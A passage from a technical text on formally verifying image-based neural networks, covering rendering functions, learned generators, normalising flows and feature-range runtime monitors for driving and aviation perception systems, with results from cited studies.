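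A 20-centimetre requirement, like the one in the lane-keeping example, therefore fails. But the tiles show where the network is reliable, and in 99% of the state space the offset error is below 2.65 units, or 13 centimetres. This percentage counts all positions and angles equally, although a car visits some more often than others.

Part of the error may be unavoidable if two states produce the same picture, like the pedestrian and the poster. If the two states are 10 units apart, any network is wrong by at least 5 units in one of them. Yang and Rinard allow for this by measuring the error against every state that could have produced the picture.

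The later version of their paper adds a second study, in which a network uses a LiDAR measurement to classify a road sign as one of three shapes. A LiDAR sends out laser beams and records the distance at which each one hits something. The state consists of the sensor's position and the sign's shape. A classification is either right or wrong, so the error in each tile is 0 or 1. The result is a map of the positions where the network is proved correct and where it may be wrong.

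### What wider ranges cost

In step 3, Tiler loses the link between the pixels, as in the two-pixel example. Smaller tiles reduce the resulting error. In that example, splitting the brightness range from −0.1 to 0.1 into ten pieces makes each box ten times narrower and reduces the variation of f within a box from 0.4 to 0.04. Some error remains because the true variation is zero, and the verifier must now run ten queries instead of one.

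Yang and Rinard varied the tile size from 0.05 to 0.8 and found that smaller tiles always gave tighter bounds. The total time was lowest at 0.2. It rose for smaller tiles because there were more of them to process, and for larger tiles because wider boxes leave more ReLUs with an undecided sign, which added more time per tile than having fewer tiles saved. Even a perfect network gets an error bound as large as the tile, since the method compares two ranges without matching each output to its state.

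Each new variable multiplies the number of tiles. Adding camera height in 100 steps would increase the running time from 15 hours to about two months on the same machines, and adding light strength in another 100 steps would increase it to 17 years. Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for problems with few state variables and a precisely modelled sensor, and these figures suggest that the number of variables must be very small.

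A verifier can avoid the boxes if it can represent g exactly, as with the brightness input of the runway network. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) does this for a robot that steers by LiDAR. A beam pointing east at a wall at x = 10 metres returns 10 − x, where x is the robot's position. If the wall ends and the next one stands at x = 15 metres, the reading jumps by 5 metres as the robot passes the end. The method therefore divides the workspace into regions where every reading is a linear function of position plus a constant, and adds these formulas to the constraints that describe the network.

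Camera position is harder to handle because perspective divides by distance. In an image taken from an aircraft approaching a runway, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears 1,000 · X/Z pixels from the centre, for the same focal length as before. A runway 45 metres wide spans 15 pixels from 3 kilometres away and 45 pixels from 1 kilometre. If the distance to its near end is between 1,000 and 1,100 metres and the aircraft is at most 5 metres off the centreline, the near left corner appears between 15.9 and 27.5 pixels left of centre. Along the runway's near edge, pixels further left always show grass, pixels between the ranges for the two corners always show runway, and the 12 or so pixels within the left corner's range can show either. Narrower ranges of distance and offset leave fewer uncertain pixels.

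Images drawn by formula show only what someone has written into the formula. A more realistic rendering function g can be built from photographs by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many blurred, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, shape and colour. The renderer sorts the blobs by distance and blends those that lie along each pixel's ray. These steps are explicit arithmetic, so a program can in principle bound the value of every pixel over a range of camera positions. Computing these bounds is called abstract rendering.

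The sorting makes these bounds loose. Suppose a white blob and a black blob overlap in front of a black background, and each blocks 80% of the light from behind it. The pixel's value is 0.8 with the white blob in front, but 0.16 with the black one in front, because only a fifth of the white blob's 0.8 gets through. If the order changes within the camera range, the pixel's range has to include both values. Real scenes contain many such overlaps, and a wider range of positions allows more of them to change order. The picture also keeps the lighting and objects from the day of the photographs.

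### Images the function cannot produce

A proof about f(g(s)) covers exactly the images that g can produce, plus those in any box added around them. In Yang and Rinard's world, every patch of bare road has the value 0.3 and the sky is always 0, with no asphalt texture, shadows, worn paint or other cars. The proof therefore does not bound the error when a lorry hides the centreline, low sun spreads glare over half the picture, a drop of water blurs part of it, or a faulty sensor delivers a row of dead pixels. To cover any of these cases, someone has to anticipate it and add a new variable and a new part to g, because widening the range of δ or θ is not enough.

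Girard-Satabin and colleagues ask that a simulator's pictures look enough like real ones and that its settings cover the variety of situations the system will meet. They can't write either condition as a formula, because that would again require a description of all plausible pictures.

A system can check whether an incoming picture fits the model. Tiler stores a box for each tile, so Yang and Rinard suggest searching for a stored box that contains the new picture and flagging the picture if there is none. They tested this on three sets of 1,000 pictures. The check accepted every picture from the original model and flagged every picture in the other two sets, one with random noise of scale 0.1 and one from a road with lanes 60 units wide instead of 50. Searching only the tiles near the network's own estimate cut the time per picture from 1.1 seconds to 0.07.

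With a real camera, this check would flag nearly every picture. The upper half of each picture is sky, and its 512 pixels have the value 0 in every tile, so the boxes have no width there. If sensor noise changes one of those pixels by a single level, the picture falls outside every box. Under Yang and Rinard's definition, g can return a set of pictures for each state, so an engineer can include noise by widening every box. The verifier then has to prove the property for the wider boxes.

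### Comparing the function with a real camera

One can measure how much widening a real camera requires by putting the car at known positions, photographing the road, and comparing each photograph with the picture that g computes for the same state. If no pixel value ever differs by more than ρ, every real photograph lies in the neighbourhood of radius ρ around the computed picture, and a proof over all these neighbourhoods covers the camera.

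The difficulty is the size of ρ. In the earlier example of a network with 3,072 inputs, interval bounds could prove the property only up to about 2.5 levels. Real asphalt will probably differ from a uniform grey road by more than that, and one glint of sunlight that raises a pixel from 0.3 to 1.0 makes ρ equal to 0.7, when a ρ of 1 would allow every image in the pixel cube. In the runway-object study, which used a trained network, the number of proofs fell from 1,073 to 194 when Elboher and colleagues let each pixel differ by up to 0.05 on top of a brightness shift of up to 0.1.

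The measurement also covers only a sample of photographs. If 3,000 photographs all stay within ρ, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 frames exceed it, provided the photographs represent the conditions in which the car will drive.

Comparing the network's outputs on real and computed pictures may be more useful than comparing pixels, because differences in texture that don't affect the output then don't matter. If the outputs for a photograph and its computed picture differ by at most 5 centimetres, and the proof limits the error on computed pictures to 13 centimetres, the error on the photograph is at most 18 centimetres. Somebody who has photographs with known positions could measure the network's error on them directly. The proof adds a bound for positions between those photographs, but only if the 5-centimetre limit also holds there, which the photographs can support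 but not prove.

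## Sets of images described by a learned generator

Yang and Rinard's road has no worn paint or shadows because nobody wrote formulas for them. A generator can learn such details from example pictures instead. It is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and its developers train it until its pictures resemble the examples. With G for the generator and f for the network under test, the query is

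for every c in C and every z in Z, f(G(c, z)) is acceptable.

The numbers c are named settings, such as the distance to a lane marking. The numbers z, called latent variables, account for whatever else varies among the examples. Training determines what each latent variable represents, so it usually has no name or unit.

### From example pictures to a query

The simplest generator is a decoder trained on labelled pictures. Suppose each picture is labelled with the camera's distance d from a lane marking and its angle θ to the marking. The decoder produces a picture from d and θ, and training adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the difference between that picture and the original.

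If the examples vary in a way that the labels don't record, the decoder averages them. Suppose the marking is intact in half of the pictures taken from one position and broken in the other half. A pixel in the gap is then 1 in half of the examples and 0 in the rest, so the decoder learns a value near 0.5 and produces a grey patch that appears in no example. With a latent variable as an additional input, the decoder can represent the width of the gap.

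The engineer puts the generator in front of the network under test, as with the hand-built functions. The verifier can split the ranges of the few inputs c and z, but it also has to bound every neuron in the generator.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, applied this to a network that estimates d. They took 10,000 pictures in a driving simulator, reduced them to 16 by 16 pixels and trained both the decoder and the estimator on them. They then divided the range of positions, from 0.37 to 3 metres left of the marking, and the range of angles into 400 cells. For each cell they asked a solver to prove that

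|f(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

for every d and θ in the cell. Because d is an input of the joined network, the query can compare the estimate with the true distance directly, which Yang and Rinard's tiles did not allow.

In a second experiment, they painted a gap of varying width into about half of the training pictures and gave the decoder one latent variable, z, to represent it. The model was a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network reads each training picture and gives the decoder a value of z. The encoder had to be small, because otherwise changing z also changed the apparent position of the camera.

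| Experiment | Permitted error | Cells | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact line | 0.25 m | 400 | 218 | 56 | 126 |
| Line with a possible gap | 0.5 m | 242 | 89 | 88 | 65 |

In the first experiment, the counterexamples lay close to the marking at negative angles and almost 3 metres from it at positive angles. These locations are more useful than a failure rate because they show where the estimator needs improvement. The computation took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once, although the two networks together had only about 8,600 parameters.

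The second experiment leaves out most of the gaps that the decoder can draw. The table's results are for z between −0.1 and 0.1. If z follows the standard normal distribution, which such training usually aims for, only 8% of its values lie in that range. Serrano and colleagues also examined the range from 0.2 to 0.3, which adds 4%.

### Generators trained by competition

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a discriminator network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, while a generator network learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Training doesn't compare each generated picture with a particular example. In the conditional version, the generator also receives a named setting and learns to produce a picture that fits it. GAN pictures tend to be sharper than a decoder's because the discriminator can easily recognise a blurred average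 as fake.

Like a decoder with latent variables, a conditional GAN lets an engineer state a property for every distance in a range and every latent value in a box. Only the distance has a clear meaning, so the engineer cannot tell from a bound such as "z₁ is between −0.8 and 0.8" whether the set includes images of wet roads.

Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark built this way. The generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four latent variables, and produces an image of the view from the following car at 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The discriminator takes this image and outputs an estimate of the distance along with a real-or-fake score. The benchmark's eight networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. In each of the 21 questions, the five inputs vary over small ranges, and the verifier must determine whether the estimated distance stays within a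 slightly wider range around the requested distance.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight of the properties and found counterexamples to twelve. This is a good result for the verifiers, although the small input ranges made the task easier. The proofs show that the discriminator's distance estimate approximately matches the distance given to the generator as input, but they do not cover a driving network. Both networks come from the same training process, so their distances could match without being correct for photographs.

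Another benchmark in the same competition does include a controller, which steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues introduced it in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). The joined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Each of the 60 questions is whether the controller's output stays close to that of a simpler, piecewise linear model. Nine tools answered all of them in 2026, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs justify using the simpler model for the generated pictures in those ranges, but they don't establish that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, which also depends on how it moves.

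### Turning a probability into a set of latent values

A normalising flow can both generate images and calculate how likely a given image is, which a decoder or a GAN normally can't do. It consists only of reversible steps, so every image x corresponds to exactly one list of latent values z, with as many entries as x has pixel values.

One such step, called additive coupling, splits the list into two parts a and b and returns

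a and b + m(a),

where m can be any neural network. Subtracting m(a) undoes the step. Although m may be complicated, the step never stretches or compresses volume, because for each fixed a it only shifts b. A flow made of such steps therefore gives a picture the same probability density as its latent list. The most likely pictures come from the most likely latent lists.

This makes it possible to convert a probability into a precondition. Take a picture with two pixel values, and suppose that z₁ and z₂ independently follow the Laplace distribution, which has density ½e^(−|z|). Their joint density is

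¼e^(−(|z₁| + |z₂|)),

which depends only on the sum of the absolute values. The most likely latent lists are those with |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ r for some r, and the probability of drawing one of them is

1 − (1 + r)e^(−r).

The bound r on |z₁| + |z₂| is 3.89 for the most likely 90% of pictures and 6.64 for the most likely 99%. The precondition for 99% is therefore |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 6.64, a diamond that linear inequalities describe exactly. With the more common normal distribution, the region would be a circle, which linear inequalities can only approximate.

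Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) prove in *VeriFlow* that the general result holds whenever each step changes volume by a constant factor and the density of z falls steadily with its distance from zero. If the networks m use ReLUs, the whole flow is also piecewise linear, which suits ordinary verifiers.

They argue that GANs and autoencoders lack this probabilistic control, which is only partly true. If an engineer draws a GAN's latent variables from a known distribution, a set that contains 99% of the latent values also produces at least 99% of the GAN's pictures. The flow adds a way to compute z from a picture. An engineer can run the flow in reverse on many photographs not used in training and check whether the sum of the absolute values in z is below r for about 99% of them. This test matters because the 99% refers to the learned distribution, not to real photographs.

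Without the threshold, the flow excludes nothing, since every array of pixel values has some z. The flow also lacks the main computational advantage of a decoder, because a small colour picture requires 3,072 latent variables.

Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, provide some evidence of how much the number of latent variables matters. They studied systems that send a picture by radio as a short list of latent values, which a decoder turns back into a picture for a classifier to classify. They tried to prove that interference with the latent values doesn't change the class. They proved 263 of 600 such properties, including about half of those with 16 latent variables and almost none of those with 64. Harder proofs explain only part of that difference, since an attacker who can disturb 64 values also has more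 ways to change the class.

### Counterexamples with and without a flow

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, with a separate flow for each digit. They asked whether a classifier is always confident when it assigns a particular label. When the verifier could choose any array of pixel values, it returned irrelevant noise. When they restricted it to likely images from the flow, the counterexamples looked like a 7 and an 8. A developer can learn from a recognisable digit that the classifier labels with low confidence.

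They also used two thresholds to select atypical digits, keeping the least likely 10% of pictures except the most extreme 1%. In that region they checked the opposite property, that the classifier is never very confident. The verifier again found recognisable, oddly drawn digits that violated this property. The thresholds let engineers specify inputs that are "unusual but still plausible", which no pixel neighbourhood can express.

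The experiments provide less support for proofs. Their set of likely pictures contained only the most likely 1% of those the flow would generate. If the 100 latent variables follow independent Laplace distributions as above, r is about 78 for this set and 125 for the most likely 99%, which has about 10²⁰ times the volume.

Even for the 1% set, the completed proofs cover only part of the set. One of the two verifiers, ERAN, required its starting set to be a zonotope, and the 100-dimensional diamond is not one. When the part was small enough, both verifiers proved in seconds that classifiers with up to 15 layers recognise the generated zeros. As the part grew, the other verifier, Marabou, reached its 200-second limit on a set that took ERAN 20 milliseconds.

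### Driving controllers with eight latent variables

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the decoder method to larger networks. They recorded images and steering commands in the driving simulator CARLA and reduced the images to 80 by 64 pixels in greyscale. An autoencoder compressed each image to eight latent variables. They joined its decoder to each of two steering controllers, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, and verified the joined networks with α,β-CROWN.

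None of the eight variables represents curvature, so an engineer can't write "the road bends right" as a range. Parameshwaran and Wang instead collect the latent values of pictures that belong to a steering range, such as 0.1 to 0.4, and take their convex hull. The property is that the controller steers within the same range for every picture decoded from the hull. Three of their five properties have this form, and the other two concern only the sign of the steering command.

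Both controllers passed all five, and each proof took less than a second. Parameshwaran and Wang then added pictures with altered brightness or motion blur and trained new autoencoders on the larger collections. Of 50 further checks, 45 succeeded. NvidiaNet failed three times, always on the range from 0.1 to 0.4, and ResNet18 failed twice when brightness varied between 50% and 150% of the original. (They write "SAT" for a proved property, the reverse of the usual convention.)

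The meaning of these proofs depends on how the images were labelled. The formula that defines the sets sorts images by the controller's own output. If the controller steers right at a left-hand bend, the image is therefore placed among the right turns, where steering right is the required answer. The paper also describes labels recorded by the simulator's autopilot. With those labels, a proof would compare the controller with a reference driver, which is far more informative.

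### From a generated picture to a photograph

A proof over generated pictures covers a photograph directly only if the generator can produce exactly that photograph. A generator with a few latent variables can almost never do this, because camera noise changes thousands of pixel values independently. Serrano and colleagues' decoder couldn't exactly reproduce even its own training pictures, averaging 0.823 on a similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures.

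One can try to bridge the gap by assuming that every relevant photograph lies near some generated picture. Let x be a photograph with true distance d, and let x′ be a generated picture for the same d. Suppose that the Euclidean distance between them is at most δ, and that the network's output changes by at most L metres per unit of that distance. If the verifier has proved an error of at most e on generated pictures, then

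|f(x) − d| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − d| ≤ Lδ + e.

With a verified error of 0.4 metres, L = 5 and δ = 2, the guaranteed error bound for the photograph is 5 · 2 + 0.4 = 10.4 metres, which is useless for staying in a lane. If the nearest generated picture corresponds to a different distance, the bound grows by that difference.

A generator with δ = 2 can still be quite accurate. On a small colour picture with 3,072 values, a δ of 2 corresponds to a typical difference of about nine brightness levels per value. Lowering the guarantee to 0.5 metres would require a δ of at most 0.02, or less than a tenth of a level per value. Rounding such a picture to whole levels moves it by about 0.06, which adds 0.3 metres when L is 5, so even a generator whose only error was rounding would miss the target.

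A smaller L tightens the guarantee, but at L = 1 and δ = 2 it is still 2.4 metres. Widening each generated picture into a neighbourhood, as with the hand-built road, might give a tighter result, but it would make every pixel value an input again.

The bound is loose because L measures the change to which the network is most sensitive. Comparing outputs instead of pixels helps, as it did with hand-built pictures. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that, for any picture x and its reconstruction x̂, f(x) and f(x̂) differ by at most a small amount, which they aim to keep near 1% of the output.

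With a learned generator, the argument also requires the latent values of x to lie within the verified set. The proof can't establish either condition.

### Faults in either network

The strongest argument for using a learned generator is that a failed proof can produce a counterexample that engineers can test. In Serrano and colleagues' method, a counterexample consists of a distance and an angle, so an engineer can place the simulated car in that position, render an image with the simulator and run the estimator on it. If the estimate is wrong again, the estimator has a fault; if it is right, the decoder's image of that position was probably inaccurate. Both findings are useful, and neither requires the decoder to cover every relevant image. A counterexample that also depends on a latent variable with no assigned meaning is harder to reproduce in the simulator, so a person has to inspect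 the generated image.

Successful proofs also have some value. Serrano and colleagues took their training pictures at fixed steps of camera angle, and their decoder generates the views between them, so a proof for a cell also covers angles that the training pictures skip. The set is also large in a way that matters to an engineer, because it covers a range of positions rather than a few brightness levels around one photograph.

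But a proof can succeed even when both networks share a fault. Suppose a badly mounted sensor makes all the distance labels 20 centimetres too small. For a distance of 1 metre, the decoder draws the view from 1.2 metres. The estimator, trained on the same labels, outputs 1 metre for that view. The two agree and the proof succeeds, although the estimator is wrong by 20 centimetres on every real picture. Labels from a simulator avoid this particular error. Training the two networks on separate data, as Xie and colleagues advise for their specification networks, would make shared errors less likely.

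### What the generator has never drawn

A generator learns from a finite collection of images, so it can leave out rare situations. Suppose a reflection hides the lane marking in one of every 20,000 frames. At 30 frames per second, that happens once every 11 minutes on average, yet a random collection of 10,000 frames has a 61% chance of containing no example. Even if the collection contains a few examples, the trained generator may not reproduce them. A GAN's discriminator can fail to distinguish generated images from real ones even when the generator never produces the rare kind, and blurring a few unusual examples hardly increases a decoder's average error.

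Serrano and colleagues mention, but do not use, two measurements that separate these problems. Precision describes how realistic the generated images are, and recall describes how much of the variety in real images the generator covers. A safety argument needs recall above all, because any image the generator misses drops out of the proof unnoticed. For the same reason, a missed stop sign does more harm than a false alarm in Xie and colleagues' method.

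The pictures a generator misses are also likely to be the ones on which the network under test fails. Developers often train the network on the same collection as the generator, or on one gathered in the same way, so pictures too rare for the generator to learn are probably too rare for the network to handle well. A generator that misses only a small share of pictures can therefore miss a large share of the network's failures.

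Sometimes the method excludes unusual pictures on purpose. Parameshwaran and Wang build each convex hull from latent values within two standard deviations of the mean. That limit would keep 95% of the values of a single normally distributed variable, but they apply it to the distance in all eight dimensions. If the eight variables are independent and equally spread, only 14% of the values are that close to the mean. They describe the hull as an under-approximation and enlarge it slightly, by 0.05 in their worked example, to include edge cases. That enlargement is too small to make up for a cut of that size.

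With a flow, the engineer at least chooses the excluded share explicitly and can check it against new photographs. That check has the same limit as the training, because an event missing from the new photographs does not affect the count. The developers would need about 60,000 independently chosen frames for a 95% chance of seeing the reflection even once, and one picture would probably not be enough to train the generator to produce it.

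## Limits on internal features, checked while the system runs

If a generator never draws a reflection on the road, the proof does not cover images with one, and the car raises no warning when a reflection appears. The car can raise a warning if the precondition limits values that the network already computes. Each layer turns the image into a list of neuron values, often called features. An engineer can record the range of each feature over the training images, prove the property for every combination of values within those ranges, and program the car to raise a warning when a new image produces a value outside them.

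Cheng and colleagues developed this method for the Audi network from the steering example, which is a backup for another system. The network's images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and from different lanes.

### Starting in the middle of the network

Let n(x) be the list of features that image x produces at a chosen late layer, and let r stand for the layers after it, so that f(x) = r(n(x)). The method has four steps:

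1. Run the training images through the network and record the smallest and largest value of each feature. A feature that varies between −0.1 and 0.6 gets the range [−0.1, 0.6]. Together, the ranges form a box S.
2. Have people label the training images by whether the road bends right, and train a small classifier h that reads the features and reproduces every label.
3. Ask a verifier to prove that r(v) is not "far left" for every v in S with h(v) = "bends right".
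4. In operation, compare n(x) with S on every frame and raise a warning if any feature lies outside its range.

The query contains no pixels. Leaving out the early layers is sound because they affect the output only through the features, and it makes the problem much smaller. The remaining layers of the Audi network used only ReLUs and batch normalisation, a rescaling step that is linear once training has ended, so exact solvers could handle them.

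Computing S by pushing the whole pixel cube through the early layers would give a box that contains the features of every possible image, so the proof would need no monitor. Cheng and colleagues rejected this approach because the bounds are too wide and admit images that can't occur under the operating conditions. The counterexamples from the cube that experts rejected included images without any texture. The recorded ranges exclude many of these unrealistic images, but they may also exclude relevant ones, so the car needs the monitor.

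Using the recorded ranges, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. This proof depends on the monitor and the classifier. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight at such a bend. They suspect the proof failed because of a limitation of the network itself, though the recorded ranges may also allow combinations of features that no image produces.

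The method failed at the second step for another condition, the presence of other road users in the adjacent lanes. The classifier that Cheng and colleagues trained to detect it did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network with only a few outputs tends to discard information unrelated to them before its last layers. The method therefore works only for conditions that can still be detected from the chosen layer. An earlier layer retains more information but leaves more of the network to verify.

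### Recording how features vary together

Suppose the layer has two neurons, n₁ and n₂, and the two training images produce the features (0,0) and (1,1). Each feature ranges from 0 to 1, so the box also contains (1,0), which neither image produces. If the output is n₁ − n₂ and must not exceed 0.5, the proof fails because the output at (1,0) is 1.

The difference n₂ − n₁ is 0 for both images. If we record this difference and require it to stay at 0, we exclude (1,0), where it is −1. The remaining set still contains blends such as (½,½), but the output is 0 at every point in it, so the proof succeeds.

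Cheng and colleagues found that minimum and maximum values alone were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons in the layer. This adds little work because 1,000 neurons have only 999 such differences, but it leaves out most of their 499,500 pairs, and the informative pairs may not be neighbours. Even for neighbours, the difference doesn't always help. Suppose the training images produce only the values (0,1) and (1,0) in two neighbouring neurons. The minimum and maximum values allow (1,1), and so does the recorded difference, since 0 lies between −1 and 1. Recording the sum would exclude (1,1), because the sum is 1 for every training image.

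*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes another remedy, which is to group similar training images and give each group its own box. In the first example, two groups would give two boxes of one point each, and even (½,½) would be outside both boxes. The verifier then has to prove the property for each box, and the monitor warns only if the features lie outside all of them.

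### What the proof implies for a right-hand bend

If the monitor gives no warning, n(x) lies in S. If h also outputs "bends right", the proof applies and the waypoint is not far to the left. To conclude anything about actual right-hand bends, one must know that h recognises them. Cheng and colleagues first assume that it always does, then drop the assumption and divide all images into four groups by probability:

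| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| h outputs "bends right" | α | β |
| h does not | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers the first row. In the second row, the images without a right-hand bend don't matter, because the requirement doesn't apply to them. It does apply to the other images in that row, which have probability γ, but the proof doesn't cover them. The share of frames in which the network suggests far left at a right-hand bend, with no warning, is therefore at most γ. Cheng and colleagues claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is also safe on any training images that h misses.

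This figure can make the guarantee seem stronger than it is. If 10% of frames show a right-hand bend and h misses 2% of those, then γ is 0.002, and the guarantee holds for 99.8% of all frames but only 98% of the frames with a right-hand bend. At 30 frames per second, the car meets, on average every 17 seconds, a frame that the proof doesn't cover. The network may well handle such frames correctly, but the proof doesn't show that it does. Estimating γ requires new labeled images, because h classifies all the training images correctly by construction.

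The other kind of error, β, can make a correct network fail the proof. If h misclassifies a left-hand bend as a right-hand one, the query forbids steering far left where the car should do so.

The classifier's misses are also likely to coincide with the driving network's errors, because h uses features computed by that network. If glare makes a right-hand bend produce the features of a left-hand one, the network steers left and h does not detect the right-hand bend. The proof then excludes the image on which the network fails. Even a small γ can therefore include most of the dangerous errors. Xie and colleagues' advice to keep the two networks separate helps only partly, since h shares all the early layers with the driving network.

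Without the proof, an engineer could still compare h's output with the waypoint on every frame and raise a warning if they conflict. The proof shows in advance that they can't conflict while the features stay within their ranges. That is useful on a motorway, where steering correctly through a bend is much better than getting a warning in the middle of it.

### Different images with the same features

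An image can be irrelevant even if its features fall within the recorded ranges. In the three-pixel camera example, suppose the only feature is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. The image with the bar in the middle, (0,1,0), gives 2. Uniform grey, with each pixel at one third, also gives 2, so the monitor accepts an image that the camera never produces.

Larger networks allow far more changes to an image that leave its features the same. If 100 features are weighted sums of 3,072 pixel values, an image with no pixel at its limit can change in at least 2,972 independent directions without altering any feature. ReLUs allow still more changes, because a neuron with output zero stays at zero when its input falls further. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) describe the accepted set for fully connected ReLU networks as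 up to 2ᵏ convex pieces with flat sides, where k is the number of monitored features that can be either positive or negative.

The proof covers the grey picture's features like any others, so the picture does not undermine it. The danger is a relevant image whose features match those of a different scene. If a lorry across the lane produces the same features as an empty road, the monitor raises no alarm, and neither the later layers nor any classifier attached to them can tell the two scenes apart.

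### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues had found that neighbourhoods of the training digits cover none of the test digits. They proposed a precondition that uses only the sign of each neuron's value before its ReLU. A neuron is active if this value is positive. An activation pattern consists of two sets of neurons, A and D, and an image follows the pattern if every neuron in A is active and every neuron in D is inactive. All other neurons are free.

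To find a pattern for the digit 1, they run all training images of 1s through the network. A neuron joins A if it is active for at least a share δ of them, and D if it is active for at most a share 1 − δ. With δ = 1, only neurons that behave the same way for every training image enter the pattern. Lowering δ adds neurons, so fewer images follow the pattern. Adding up the counts that Geng and colleagues give for the ten digits shows how quickly the coverage falls on the 10,000 test images:

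| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies as a 1 every array in the pixel cube that follows the pattern for that digit. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1 (84%). No neighbourhood proof covers nearly as many images that nobody has labelled in advance. At δ = 1, the pattern covers 99% of the test images of 1, but the proof fails. Even when Geng and colleagues combined this pattern with a neighbourhood of ε = 0.2, the verifier found counterexamples for four of the nine other digits.

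They also checked whether one input could follow the patterns of two digits at once. They could construct such an input for any pair of digits at δ = 1, but proved that none exists at δ = 0.99.

The proved pattern describes the network's own neurons, so Geng and colleagues go too far in calling it a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. By this definition, an array of noise that follows the pattern counts as a 1, and the proof guarantees that the network will label it a 1. The pattern is more convincing as a check on new images, though at δ = 0.99 about 22% of ordinary test digits would fail it.

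On CIFAR-10, no pattern exists at δ = 1, so Geng and colleagues used lower values and combined the patterns with neighbourhoods. At ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.9, they obtained proofs for three of seven images, and each proof ruled out only one wrong class. On the digits, patterns with a δ that low covered only 8% of the images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work by looking for patterns with as few neurons as possible, because removing a neuron from a pattern enlarges the set of images that follow it.

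### False alarms

A monitor with recorded ranges will sometimes reject perfectly ordinary images. Suppose an engineer recorded the ranges on N training images, and a new image is an independent draw from the same conditions. Among the N + 1 images, each is equally likely to have the largest value of a given feature, so the new image exceeds the recorded maximum with probability at most 1/(N + 1). The same holds for the minimum. With d features, the share of ordinary images that cause a warning is therefore at most

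2d/(N + 1).

For 100 features and 10,000 images, this is 2%. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so 10,000 frames from one drive are equivalent to far fewer independent images, and the true rate may be higher. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan's version widens each range by a small margin, which reduces false alarms but enlarges the region the verifier must cover.

Such a strict rule can become impractical with many features. In *RangeAD*, Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) monitored up to 17,664 neurons of an image classifier and set their ranges using 100,000 images, which gives a bound of 35%. They used narrower ranges, which in one version leave out the lowest and highest 1% of each neuron's values. An ordinary image then has about 350 neurons out of range, so the method counts them and raises a warning only if the count passes a threshold, such as 10% of the neurons.

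With a threshold of this kind, the monitor can accept images that the proof doesn't cover, because the proof assumes that every feature is within its range. If the monitor allows two violations, the verifier has to prove the property with any two features unrestricted, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 features. The recent detection results below come from monitors with such thresholds. They show how well features separate familiar images from foreign ones, but the monitors couldn't support a proof without changes.

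### Missed warnings

The strict monitor always flags a feature outside its range, since it only compares numbers. But it can fail to flag a foreign image or a wrong output. Hinkamp and colleagues measured the detection of foreign images by the probability that a foreign image gets a higher count than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their results lay between 0.91 and 0.99, depending on the layer, the ranges and the foreign images. The foreign images were astronomy pictures and optical illusions with animals, which are probably easier to recognise as foreign than the odd scenes a car meets on a motorway.

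Yahiaoui and colleagues give figures that are easier to translate into driving. They set the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of foreign images, then count how many familiar images it wrongly flags. The ranges below cover four versions of their method:

| Familiar images | False alarms, very different foreign images | False alarms, similar foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18–20% | 34% |
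| CIFAR-100 | 41–43% | 57–61% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 22–37% | 66–74% |

The method is competitive with the others in the comparison. On ImageNet, when the foreign images were similar to the familiar ones, even the best of the other methods flagged 60% of the familiar images. At such rates, a car that handed over control at every warning would rarely drive itself.

Even perfect recognition of foreign images would not catch every wrong output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that a network can misread an image that resembles its training data and correctly read one that doesn't. For a network that finds runways during landing, they therefore judge a monitor by three measures:

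- safety gain, the share of images that the network misreads and the monitor rejects;
- residual hazard, the share that the network misreads and the monitor accepts;
- availability cost, the share that the network reads correctly and the monitor rejects.

Computing these requires the ground truth, which is available for test images but not in flight. Their box monitor examines features that belong to each detected runway and records ranges only from correct detections. If the network misses the runway, the monitor may have nothing to examine. *TRIM* (2026) raises this problem for networks that detect objects with lidar, where a missed object may leave no candidate detection.

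The choice of layer also involves a trade-off between monitoring and proof. *TRIM* cites evidence that early layers of lidar detectors are more informative for a monitor than the final ones, but the proof is easiest from a late layer. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that adding earlier layers improved the recognition of very different images but barely helped with similar ones, and on CIFAR-100 made it worse. An engineer can monitor additional layers without weakening the proof, but this causes more false alarms.

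### When operation widens the ranges

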